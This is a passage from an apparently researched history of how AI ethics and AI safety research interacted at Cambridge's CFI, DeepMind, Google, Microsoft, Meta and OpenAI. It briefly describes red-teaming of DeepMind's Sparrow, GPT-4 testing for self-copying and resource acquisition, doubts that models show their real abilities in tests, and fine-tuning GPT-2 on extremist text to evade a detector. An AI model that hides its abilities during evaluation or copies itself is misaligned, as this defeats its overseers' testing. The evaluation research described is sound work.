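In another 2020 paper, "The Problem with Intelligence", Cave applied the same kind of history to the fear of superintelligence. He described how colonial rulers, eugenicists and defenders of male authority had used claims of superior intelligence to justify ruling others. He suggested that people who have absorbed this idea may find it natural to expect a more intelligent machine to dominate them. Even if he is right, the fear could still be correct, since a machine's behaviour does not depend on the history of the word "intelligence". But his argument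 gives safety researchers a reason to spell out why intelligence should lead to domination. The paper is also one of the few works from CFI that apply a method from AI ethics to the central worry of AI safety.

### Testing what machines can do

Researchers in Kinds of Intelligence hoped that a better understanding of minds would help predict the arrival of human-level AI and assess its risks, according to the University of Cambridge. They borrowed their tests from psychologists who study animals and young children. A toddler who looks behind a cushion for a hidden toy has "object permanence", the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. Adults hardly ever fail at this, so ordinary intelligence tests leave it out.

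*"Low-Level" Cognitive Skills*, by Cheke, Halina and Crosby, describes the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which entrants trained agents in a simulated arena using a small set of objects, such as walls, ramps and food. The agents could practise with every object, but the organisers kept the tests secret. To have a chance, an agent had to learn how walls hide food, for example, rather than just memorise a route.

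Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later gave a selection of the tests to 52 children aged six to ten and compared them with 30 of the AI entries. In "Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment" (2022), they reported that the children and the AI agents did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children did much better when they had to take a detour or remember a hidden object. The agents date from 2019, so the result doesn't show how models in 2026 would perform. The test design is still useful because it distinguishes having an ability from having practised a particular task.

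The same group has since turned to language models. In "General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power" (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues rated thousands of test questions on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or knowledge each question required. They gave the questions to 15 models and worked out how demanding a question each model could handle on every scale. Unlike an overall benchmark score, these profiles could predict whether a model would answer a new question correctly, even when the question was of a different kind from those in the original tests.

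### Four careers

**Stephen Cave** has run CFI for most of its existence. He earned a doctorate in philosophy at Cambridge and then joined the Foreign Office, where he oversaw international negotiations, according to the University of Cambridge. The university announced his appointment as executive director in July 2016. He later became the centre's academic director and then head of the institute that now contains it. He has also written about immortality, which he opposes.

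**Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh**, a genomics researcher by training, moved his main work from CSER to the centre he had proposed. He is still director of AI:FAR and associate director for research strategy there, according to the centre's *AI: Futures and responsibility*. In 2020 he, Whittlestone and others wrote about the mistrust between the regions that lead in AI, and looked for ethical principles that those regions already share. In 2025 he and many others wrote the Singapore Consensus, an international list of priorities for AI safety research.

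**Jess Whittlestone** was a senior research fellow from 2018 to 2021 and moved between the two fields more often than anyone else at CFI. Besides the Nuffield roadmap, she wrote on personalised advertising, early warning signs of dramatic progress in AI, and whether researchers should publish work that others could misuse. She then became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank on extreme risks. In 2023 she co-wrote "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks", a DeepMind-led paper on testing models for dangerous abilities. Her work since leaving CFI has been mostly about safety and regulation.

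**Adrian Weller** held senior jobs in finance before his doctorate in computer science at Columbia. He led Trust and Society while also working in Cambridge's machine learning group. In February 2018 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science, made him its programme director for AI, according to a notice that the biotechnology company Aitia (2018) reposted. He later led the institute's work on safe and ethical AI.

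Weller's "Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment" (2020), written with Umang Bhatt and others, compares what researchers hoped explanations would do with how companies used them. The team interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations. Most of the explanations went to engineers debugging a model rather than to the people affected by its decisions. Debugging is closer to what safety researchers want from explanations, while AI ethics researchers want them to serve the people affected.

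### Did the programmes mix?

Cave co-wrote six items on AI:FAR's publication list, all from 2019 to 2021 and all with at least one of Whittlestone and Ó hÉigeartaigh. They include the Nuffield roadmap, a short paper that came out of it, an article in the *BMJ* on using AI ethically against covid-19, and evidence to the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister. One of the six hardly counts as co-written, because it is a round-up in which a journal's contributors answered separately.

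The link between AI:FAR and the humanities scholars depended on two or three people, and the list includes no joint papers from after Whittlestone left. Most of the earlier joint papers were on AI ethics, with a safety researcher among the authors. The clearest exceptions are a few papers, by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh and by other staff, which argue that dividing concerns into near-term and long-term hides problems that belong to both.

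Staff pages suggest more mixing than this. AI:FAR's page includes Kerry McInerney and Eleanor Drage, who study gender, race and technology, but neither appears as an author on its publication list. The Centre's *Global Politics of AI* page places a project shared by McInerney and Belfield in both AI:FAR and Narratives and Justice. They aim to "defuse harmful language around international AI competition". Belfield had co-written an essay in 2022 warning policymakers against claims of new arms races, and in "Yellow Techno-Peril" (2024) McInerney criticised the anti-Chinese racism in American talk of an AI race. The subject suits a joint project because the same rhetoric worries them for different reasons. AI:FAR lists no paper by the two of them together, but a publication list would not include conversations or events that they organised.

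Weller's programme produced one substantial joint work on the list, "Filling Gaps in Trustworthy Development of AI" (2021), a follow-up to an OpenAI-led report. In it, Avin, Belfield, Weller and others recommended ways for outsiders to check a developer's promises, including independent audits, a shared record of incidents, and payments to anyone who finds a bias or a safety fault. A company can use the same measures for both kinds of fault, which makes the paper a better example of cooperation than the signatures on a broad statement of principles.

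AI:FAR had a much stronger connection with Kinds of Intelligence. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who belonged to both groups, co-wrote six of the 17 papers that AI:FAR lists for 2025. He and his colleagues shared the practical task of finding out what a system can do, which anyone must know before judging whether it is dangerous.

AI:FAR's own work also covered both ethics and safety. In 2024 Giulio Corsi and Raphael Hernandes audited the diversity of Google's news search results in Brazil, Britain and the United States, a typical AI ethics study. In 2023 John Burden of AI:FAR joined Alan Chan and others in writing "Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems", a paper for FAccT. They asked the conference's audience to prepare for systems that pursue goals, plan ahead and act with little instruction or human intervention. Most of the authors worked elsewhere, so CFI can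 claim only a small part of the credit.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's term "compartmentalized coexistence" therefore describes the relation between AI:FAR and Narratives and Justice fairly well, but not the centre as a whole. In 2023 Dorian Peters, a designer and associate director at CFI, praised her colleagues for respecting one another's methods and said they were free of academic tribalism. Her account is consistent with the separation between the two groups, since people may get on well for years without needing to write a paper together.

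### A new institute and the end of the grant

On 21 November 2023 Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity, with Cave as director. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, it brought together CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, whose members build AI systems. This put CFI under the same management as CSER, which had proposed creating it. Each centre kept its name and its own director. Anna Korhonen, who ran the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, said her engineers could now draw on the other centres' expertise in ethics. She and Cave are now the institute's co-directors.

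Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in April 2024. The centre no longer had an Oxford branch by that August, when the University of Cambridge (2024) named only Imperial and Berkeley as partners in a job advertisement.

The University of Cambridge's *Research Professor and Executive Director* advertised a one-year, part-time secondment from 1 January 2026 to cover for Cave at CFI because of his new duties. Rachel Adams took the post. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams* announced that she was starting "this week" but gave no date, so she most likely started in January 2026. ECOSOC's *Rachel Adams Bio* (2025) had already listed her as a senior research fellow at CFI in May 2025.

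Rachel Adams, a specialist in inequality and human rights, now runs the Leverhulme Centre, which began as a proposal from scholars of existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh still oversees its research strategy. Adams founded the Global Centre on AI Governance and wrote *The New Empire of AI*, a book on global inequality. She also co-led the drafting of the African Union's AI strategy, according to the Globethics page *Rachel Adams*.

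The centre reached its tenth anniversary in October 2026. Neither its job advertisements nor its appeal to donors, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, mentions a successor to the founding grant. In the appeal, the University of Cambridge asks philanthropists and companies for gifts. Adams's job includes fundraising, and new lecturers must also pursue outside grants.

Teaching is the other likely source of support. CFI helps to run a part-time master's degree in AI ethics and society, and launched a full-time one in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms in 2023. By July 2026 it was also preparing a doctoral programme and running short courses with the university's publishing and examinations arm, according to the University of Cambridge's job listing *Postgraduate Coordinator*. The coordinator's job is permanent, as is the post in the university's *Assistant Professor in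 AI and Ethical Design*, which managers justified partly by student demand. Similarly, in CSER's *Director (Fixed term)*, managers made a permanent director's post conditional on the success of a new master's degree in global risk.

Permanent teaching jobs are a better source of the lasting careers Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted than a ten-year grant. They may also benefit AI ethics more than AI safety. Both of CFI's master's degrees have "ethics" in the title, and candidates for the assistant professorship needed a good knowledge of ethical and inclusive design, while knowledge of particular AI systems was only desirable. If student fees pay for more of the staff, AI ethics will have the steadier income and AI:FAR will depend more on grants.

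## Ethics units at DeepMind and other technology companies

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, launched a research unit on the social effects of AI on 3 October 2017, a year after CFI opened in Cambridge. Google, Microsoft and Meta formed similar teams. Researchers in these teams worked for the company whose products they studied, so they had a chance to change a product before anyone used it, which outside academics rarely get. But many of them lost their jobs or their access when the company reorganised.

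### DeepMind Ethics & Society

Verity Harding and Sean Legassick led the unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society. Both had worked on policy at DeepMind, and Harding had earlier advised Nick Clegg, Britain's former deputy prime minister, according to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017). They started with eight staff and expected to have about 25 within a year.

Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, said the unit aimed to show engineers how to apply ethical principles in their work and to prepare the public to foresee and steer the effects of AI. They said that all uses of AI should stay under "meaningful human control", and they praised Julia Angwin's study of racism in criminal justice algorithms. The unit also published five principles, none of which gave it the power to stop or alter a DeepMind project. Its work should serve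 the global social and environmental good, rest on rigorous evidence, be open about funding, include a diversity of voices and take account of public opinion (TechCentral.ie, *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit*, 2017).

Six unpaid outside fellows advised the staff, Temperton (2017) reported in *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move*. According to IBTimes UK, they included Nick Bostrom, who was also leading CFI's Oxford branch. With Bostrom advising and Angwin as a model, the unit nominally covered both AI ethics and AI safety, but most of the practical safety research happened elsewhere in the company. In December DeepMind (2017) described a separate, established "technical safety team" that worked to make future systems dependable and keep them under human control.

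DeepMind launched its ethics unit soon after a dispute over health data. The Royal Free London NHS trust had given DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records to test Streams, an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury. In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) suggested that an in-house team could help DeepMind avoid misusing its technology in future. DeepMind had been planning the unit for 18 months, so the ruling can't have been the original reason for it. But the data deal became public at about the time the planning began, and the criticism may well have influenced it.

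The unit's name gradually disappeared from DeepMind's research within a few years, though DeepMind apparently never announced that the unit had closed. Harding left and later ran a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge. Legassick was still publishing with DeepMind colleagues in December 2021, and so was Iason Gabriel, a philosopher who works on the question of whose values a machine should follow.

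DeepMind's leaders tried to make the whole company more independent of Google. They proposed a partial spin-out or a legal structure like a non-profit's, according to Invezz (2021). The talks with Google failed. In April 2021 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

### From colonial history to a chatbot's rules

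The group's early research was in AI ethics. William Isaac, who had studied bias in predictive policing, wrote *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) with Shakir Mohamed, a machine learning researcher at DeepMind, and Marie-Therese Png of Oxford. They argued that patterns of power from the colonial period survive in the way companies build and use algorithms. One of their examples was an American health algorithm that chose patients for extra care. It used past health spending as a proxy for need, and so rejected Black patients more often than white ones.

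Mohamed and his co-authors proposed three tactics. Engineers should question the assumptions behind their own methods, people at the centre of power should learn from those at its edges, and both should build new political communities. They also criticised the 2017 Asilomar principles for concentrating on autonomous weapons and the safety of human-level AI. They considered both subjects critical, but objected that military risks reach conflict zones in developing countries first and that the principles did not address whose values AI would represent.

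The next large project, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021), drew on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, gender studies and news reports to describe 21 risks in six areas. Its 23 authors included Isaac, Legassick and Gabriel, along with Geoffrey Irving and Zac Kenton, who worked on technical safety. Another author, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, later measured how rarely papers bridge AI ethics and AI safety.

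| Area | One of its risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model works less well for some languages and social groups |
| Information hazards | It reveals private details from its training data |
| Misinformation | It gives someone bad medical or legal advice |
| Malicious uses | It helps an attacker write harmful code |
| Human-computer interaction | It seems human, so people trust it too much |
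| Automation, access and environment | It undermines creative work |

Weidinger and her co-authors marked each risk as observed or anticipated, and looked for its origin because that could suggest where to intervene. For instance, a model can leak private information from its training data, so engineers can remove that information before training. They also warned that reducing one harm, such as toxic speech, can increase another.

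The paper left out superintelligence and other risks that depended on abilities several years away, and referred readers to the safety literature for some of them. Safety researchers had helped to write the paper, even though it left out their field's central worry. It covered nearer risks that concerned both ethics and safety researchers, such as fraud, manipulation and overtrust. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published risks, used a later version of the taxonomy as its starting point, partly because that version and related papers were among the most cited in its review.

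DeepMind used this kind of list in Sparrow, a research chatbot from September 2022. Amelia Glaese led the project with several of the taxonomy's authors, including Weidinger, Irving, Isaac and Gabriel. They wrote 23 rules, including bans on using stereotypes, pretending to be human and giving medical advice. Then they asked people to trick the chatbot into breaking one rule at a time. They used these attempts to train a second model to recognise violations, and used that model's ratings to train Sparrow. Participants who tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, about a third as often as with the original model.

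Sparrow still showed biases that appear only across many conversations. Calling one doctor "he" breaks no rule, for example, but a chatbot that calls every doctor "he" is biased. Raters checked the rules one conversation at a time, so they couldn't detect this pattern. The team had found a fairness problem that its safety method was poorly suited to fix.

### Misinformation at three layers

By 2023 the group had put "safety" in the title of its main work. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) borrowed the idea from safety engineering that accidents often come from the way parts and people interact, so testing each part alone is not enough. They proposed evaluating AI at the layers of capability, human interaction and systemic impact.

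They used misinformation as an example. In May 2023 an AI-generated picture spread on Twitter and led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market dipped briefly. Their scheme can be applied to this incident.

To assess capability, a tester would check whether a model can produce such a picture and how realistic it looks. For text, testers can count factual errors. Neither measure is enough, because a video of a scuba-diving cat is false but unlikely to mislead anyone. Automatic realism scores also match human judgement poorly.

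To study human interaction, researchers would show the picture to people and find out who believes it and whether it changes what they think or do. They should also test the remedies, because if a platform labels some pictures as fake, people may trust unlabelled fakes more.

**Systemic impact** is what happens when many people and institutions encounter such pictures. Editors may check them or republish them. Over time the public may lose trust in news, or dismiss genuine evidence of wrongdoing as fake. Researchers can watch a limited release, study the effects afterwards or make forecasts. But evidence gathered afterwards comes too late to prevent the first harm, and forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions.

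A company could thus measure a model's accuracy carefully and still know very little about whether it misleads people. This was largely true in October 2023, when Weidinger and her colleagues surveyed existing tests. Most of the tests dealt with capability, and 75% covered only text. The researchers found four tests for audio and none for video. The 83 tests for unfair or toxic portrayals of groups did not cover traits such as age, religion, disability or social class. The researchers had collected the tests known to their co-authors and reviewers, so they may have missed some.

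The scheme covers both instructions for making a biological hazard and racial stereotypes, and Weidinger and her colleagues hoped it would help AI ethics and AI safety researchers coordinate. They thought generative AI was forcing the two fields together because the same systems now raised both fields' concerns. Some of the move towards safety was a change of label, since the six areas of harm are much like those of 2021 and "safety" had come to include discrimination. The capability layer also works only if models show their real abilities during tests, and safety researchers increasingly doubt that they do.

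Later work has taken up the scheme, including *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about human disagreement in language data.

### Departures and closures at Google, Microsoft and Meta

Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and others, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the environmental impact and biases of large language models. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff. She set conditions for doing so and said she would otherwise arrange to leave. In December Google told her that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says the company fired her.

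Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, told staff that the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the team had left too little time for review. Many employees rejected this explanation, and more than 2,600 signed a letter supporting Gebru. Members of her team demanded that Google reinstate her. Some blamed racial and gender blind spots among Dean and other leaders, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*.

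Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had copied confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The company put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of a new responsible AI centre that would oversee the team. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship. Samy Bengio, a manager whom the team regarded as an ally, resigned on 6 April.

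Weidinger and her co-authors had started their taxonomy in the same autumn as the dispute, and they cite the "Stochastic Parrots" paper several times. Google's parent company let DeepMind publish at length on a subject over which Gebru had lost her job a year earlier. This difference in treatment fits Dean's account, since the taxonomy discusses remedies at length and he had found such a discussion missing from Gebru's paper. It also fits a simpler explanation, that Google had good reason to avoid a second dispute.

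Commercial pressure led Microsoft to close its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles. The team had about 30 members in 2020. The newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft reduced it to seven in October 2022 and closed it in early 2023, as it cut 10,000 jobs across the company. A manager had told the team that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft replied that it had expanded responsible AI work in its product teams and in a central office, which remained open. Former members said that the closure left a gap in product design.

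The two sides also disagreed about Bing Image Creator, a tool for generating pictures. The team had warned that the tool could harm artists by imitating their styles, and suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft began testing the tool with the public without blocking the names, whereas Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the warning.

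Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to work on generative AI products, The Information reported. Meta said these staff would continue to support responsible AI across the company. The team had already had a round of redundancies, and people familiar with it had told Business Insider that it had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before it could put its ideas into practice.

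Microsoft and Meta had a reasonable argument for putting ethics specialists in product teams. A specialist who works beside the engineers hears about a plan earlier and can propose a change while it is still easy to make. But the specialist may report to a manager whose success depends on releasing the product, and may have no colleagues to back an objection.

### DeepMind's ethics researchers from 2024 to 2026

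In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its main research team, Google Brain. As part of that change, a council inside DeepMind became responsible for ethical reviews of the most advanced models, such as Gemini, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. In early 2024 Google split up its Responsible Innovation team, an internal ethics watchdog. That April it moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*.

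By then, DeepMind's ethics researchers were turning to assistants that act for their users. Gabriel and dozens of co-authors published "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" that same month. They treated alignment as a relation between the assistant, its user, its developer and society, and the assistant could favour any one of them too much. For example, an assistant that reserves tables at five restaurants so that its user can choose later does what the user wants at the expense of the restaurants and everyone else who wants a table. An assessment of an assistant should therefore cover both the safety question of whether it follows instructions and the ethics question of whom it wrongs.

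In 2025 Weidinger and Isaac joined researchers from other companies and universities to write "Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems". They argued that AI testing should learn from fields such as aviation and medicine, where investigators keep revising their tests in response to what happens in use. Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed four years earlier, was one of the co-authors.

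Then Google reversed direction. In August 2026 it gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief AI architect, a larger role at DeepMind, as Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* explains. Later that month, news broke that DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, would move in early September to Google's global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes the transfer as part of a wider reorganisation.

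The team had tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied chatbots' psychological effects, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. These subjects span AI ethics and AI safety, and the psychological studies fit Weidinger's human interaction layer. By 2026 a single team was doing work that DeepMind had divided between an ethics unit and a safety team in 2017.

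### What a unit needs to change a product

DeepMind changed its plans for releasing the protein structures predicted by its AlphaFold system on the advice of outside experts. The company had consulted them about leaving out low-confidence predictions, and they recommended keeping them, according to The Next Web (2023). These predictions turned out to be useful because they often indicate that a protein has no fixed shape.

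This was an easy case because the experts gave their advice before the release, and following it required little of DeepMind and made the database more valuable. Microsoft's ethics team also gave its advice before a release, but blocking artists' names would have made the image generator less attractive to some users. An ethics unit shows its influence most clearly when it persuades the company to give up money or time. This is hard for outsiders to confirm because companies seldom publish the versions of products they decided not to release.

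Weidinger and her colleagues set out what an evaluation team would need in order to have "real consequences". It needs skilled staff, enough computing power and clear responsibilities. It has to finish its tests in time to influence a decision and get the results to the people making it. It should also be separate from the developers, who could otherwise tune a model to pass the tests. The list does not include a veto, so a team could meet every condition and still be overruled every time.

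Separation and early access can conflict, as the 2026 move illustrates. Moving the team out of DeepMind made it more independent of the engineers who build Gemini. But its new division exists partly to defend Google's interests before governments, and some members feared they would no longer see the engineers' work or know which questions to ask. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams together would make them better able to inform the safety of its models. Several of the researchers asked to join teams staying in DeepMind, but the company turned them down.

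## OpenAI's policy research team

A small policy team at OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, studied how to release new language models. Deciding this required evidence about every kind of harm a model might do, so the same few people studied both bias in a model's output and how criminals and propagandists might use the model.

Jack Clark, who had co-written the account of the circling boat, directed policy. Miles Brundage, lead author of the "Malicious Use" report, joined in 2018, and Irene Solaiman worked on bias and model release. At first they worried about harms short of catastrophe, such as fraud and fake news. They tested models for many harms before release, and OpenAI later extended this testing to cover biological weapons and systems that escape human control.

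### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue any text a user gave it. OpenAI made four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Larger versions generally wrote more coherently. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest version because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate someone by email or automate abuse on social media.

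| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Released at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions and a simple detector of GPT-2's text |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps between releases gave them time to study each version before deciding about the next. OpenAI also gave four universities and institutes early access. The standard contract required partners to report every four weeks and to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

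At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a *New York Times* article, picked the most readable stories and asked people whether those stories were credible. About 66% found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible. For the two larger versions, around 75% did, similar to the share for real *Times* articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, credibility differed less between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones, so the final release added less persuasive power than the one before it.

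Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre fine-tuned GPT-2 by training it further on four small collections of extremist writing. The resulting models produced text that fairly consistently matched the ideology of each collection. Fine-tuning also made GPT-2's output much harder for an existing detector to spot.

OpenAI's detector recognised text from the largest version of GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. At that accuracy, if 1% of the posts on a website came from GPT-2 and the detector erred equally often on human and machine text, humans would have written about five in six of the posts it flagged.

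The policy team also watched online forums for signs of misuse. They found people discussing misuse, but little planning and no working tools, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. They warned that they could not see what governments and skilled criminals were doing.

For the bias study, the team gave GPT-2 openings such as "The criminal was", collected at least 100 continuations of each and sorted them by hand. In the continuations, criminals were mostly men. Male victims were more often shot or stabbed, and female victims were more often sexually assaulted. "God is" tended to produce Christian text, and a sentence in Bangla often produced English or gibberish. The two largest versions did not differ significantly in bias, except that the largest handled Bangla somewhat better.

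Solaiman and her colleagues cited the research on both misuse and bias as grounds for releasing the full model. The misuse findings probably had more effect on the timing, since the bias tests gave no reason to treat the largest version differently. OpenAI put the bias findings in a model card, a short public statement of a model's uses and faults. Model cards came from AI ethics researchers, including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who had proposed them at the 2019 FAT* conference.

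The bias measurements had no obvious baseline. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021) compared GPT-2's predictions of people's jobs with US employment data. GPT-2 predicted that many women were maids or secretaries, but it separated men's and women's jobs less than the real labour market does. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether a model should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be.

It is also unclear whether the delay prevented any harm. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the delay worked or that the fears were exaggerated. Two students had meanwhile published a similar model, and the policy team conceded that secrecy could no longer keep the technology from determined people. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) criticised staged release for a different reason, which was that a company that chooses its own outside testers can drop the critical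 ones. The report recommended that a neutral board decide who gets early access.

### Bias tests for GPT-3

Tom Brown and colleagues included bias tests in the paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They gave the model phrases such as "The banker was a" and measured whether a male or a female word was more likely to come next. A male word was more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations tested. Male words were especially likely for jobs that need a lot of education or hard physical labour, while female words were more likely for nurse, midwife and receptionist.

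That October, OpenAI and Stanford researchers held a workshop on large language models. Brundage and Clark helped write it up in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Several participants doubted that anyone could define a universally unbiased model, because appropriate language depends so much on context. Participants discussed remedies that included filtering the output, testing more widely before release, and fine-tuning a model on text with the desired properties.

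### Eighty answers on values

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, tried the fine-tuning remedy on GPT-3. They worked in these steps:

1. They chose eight sensitive categories, including health, injustice and terrorism.
2. They wrote down how the model should respond in each. On human characteristics, for instance, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective.
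3. They wrote 80 questions. Seventy were on broad subjects such as history and science, and ten addressed weaknesses they had seen, such as "What makes a person beautiful?"
4. A professional writer composed answers of 40 to 340 words.
5. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the answers and tested it on 40 new questions, 34 of which resembled nothing in the training set.

Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned a control version on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, to test whether good prose alone would improve the model. Human raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which version had written it. The version trained on the 80 answers scored significantly better than both the original and the control. Its text was also less toxic according to an automatic scorer, and the benefit was largest in the largest model, with 175 billion parameters.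 On most tests of general ability, its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original's.

The fine-tuning replaced some biases with others. Before fine-tuning, the largest model's most typical words for Jewish people included a slur and "Holocaust". Afterwards they included "Intelligence", which is also a stereotype. The raters judged how well the model's outputs agreed with positions that Solaiman and Dennison had written from an American viewpoint, so a high score shows that the model followed those positions, not that they were fair. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledged this and argued that no single organisation should decide how models behave everywhere. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) called the method good progress but labour-intensive, and stressed that the values of the engineers, writers and raters all affect the result.

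In the experiment, Solaiman and Dennison thus treated alignment as a problem of both control and justice. They thanked reviewers from AI ethics and AI safety, including Gebru, DeepMind's Iason Gabriel and the safety researcher Jan Leike.

### Outside checks and economic effects

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020), by Brundage and dozens of co-authors from about 30 organisations, made ten recommendations for checking a company's promises. These included audits, payments for finding faults, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Cambridge researchers later followed up the report.

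OpenAI adopted part of this for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with major models. In 2023 it recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields including fairness, cybersecurity and biological risk to test GPT-4. One group tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The resulting report covered stereotypes, weapons and economic disruption. OpenAI chose the testers and wrote the report itself, so the process was weaker than an independent audit.

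The team also studied how language models could affect jobs. In "GPTs are GPTs" (2023), Tyna Eloundou, Pamela Mishkin and two co-authors estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models. They measured exposure and did not predict how many people would lose their jobs.

### Does ChatGPT treat Mary and John differently?

Eloundou and Mishkin then worked on a large fairness study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). The researchers noted that most work on fairness concerns people whom a system judges, such as loan applicants, and they studied chatbot users instead. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and at the time it had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

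The researchers took the first message of a real chat and had the model answer it again under different names. They used 1.1 million messages, six models and 66 kinds of task. They compared men's and women's names, and names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White Americans. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not told which answer went with which name, judged whether a pair of answers would reinforce a harmful stereotype.

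Chatbots vary their answers at random, so a difference within a single pair of answers may be chance. Suppose users ask for "ECE" projects, where "ECE" could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model picks each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of pairs will give education to the woman and engineering to the man, and another quarter will do the reverse. The researchers therefore subtracted the reverse rate from the stereotyped rate, which gives zero here. If women got education 60% of the time and men 40%, the rates would be 36% and 16%, for a net score of 20%.

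On a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. Storytelling had the highest rates, above 2% for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1% for the others. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race. They also found that biases were 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards preferred answers. Safety researchers had helped develop that technique to make models follow human wishes, and here it reduced a harm that AI ethics researchers study.

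The results for gender are more reliable than those for race. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender (1 would be perfect agreement), but at only 0.67 for Black–White comparisons and 0.34 for Hispanic–White ones. The method changes only the user's name, not the message, so it can't detect worse treatment of people who write in a dialect. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same private chats, but they can use the method elsewhere. OpenAI added the tests to the internal evaluations it uses to monitor its models.

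### Solaiman's and Brundage's careers

Clark left with Dario and Daniela Amodei to found Anthropic, which later had its own Societal Impacts team. The Obsolete Newsletter checked four papers Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020. Of their 29 authors then at OpenAI, five were still there in October 2024.

Solaiman had moved to the property company Zillow by the time the fine-tuning paper appeared. She later joined Hugging Face and continued her work on model release. Her paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats the staged release used for GPT-2 as one of several options. It also describes the leak of the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its developer offered limited access. A staged release gives researchers time to study a model only if the developer can keep it secure.

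Brundage stayed for six years and became head of policy research, then senior adviser for AGI readiness. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage's job once covered safety testing and current policy but later narrowed to preparing for AGI. By the time he left, his job therefore no longer covered both near-term and long-term risks.

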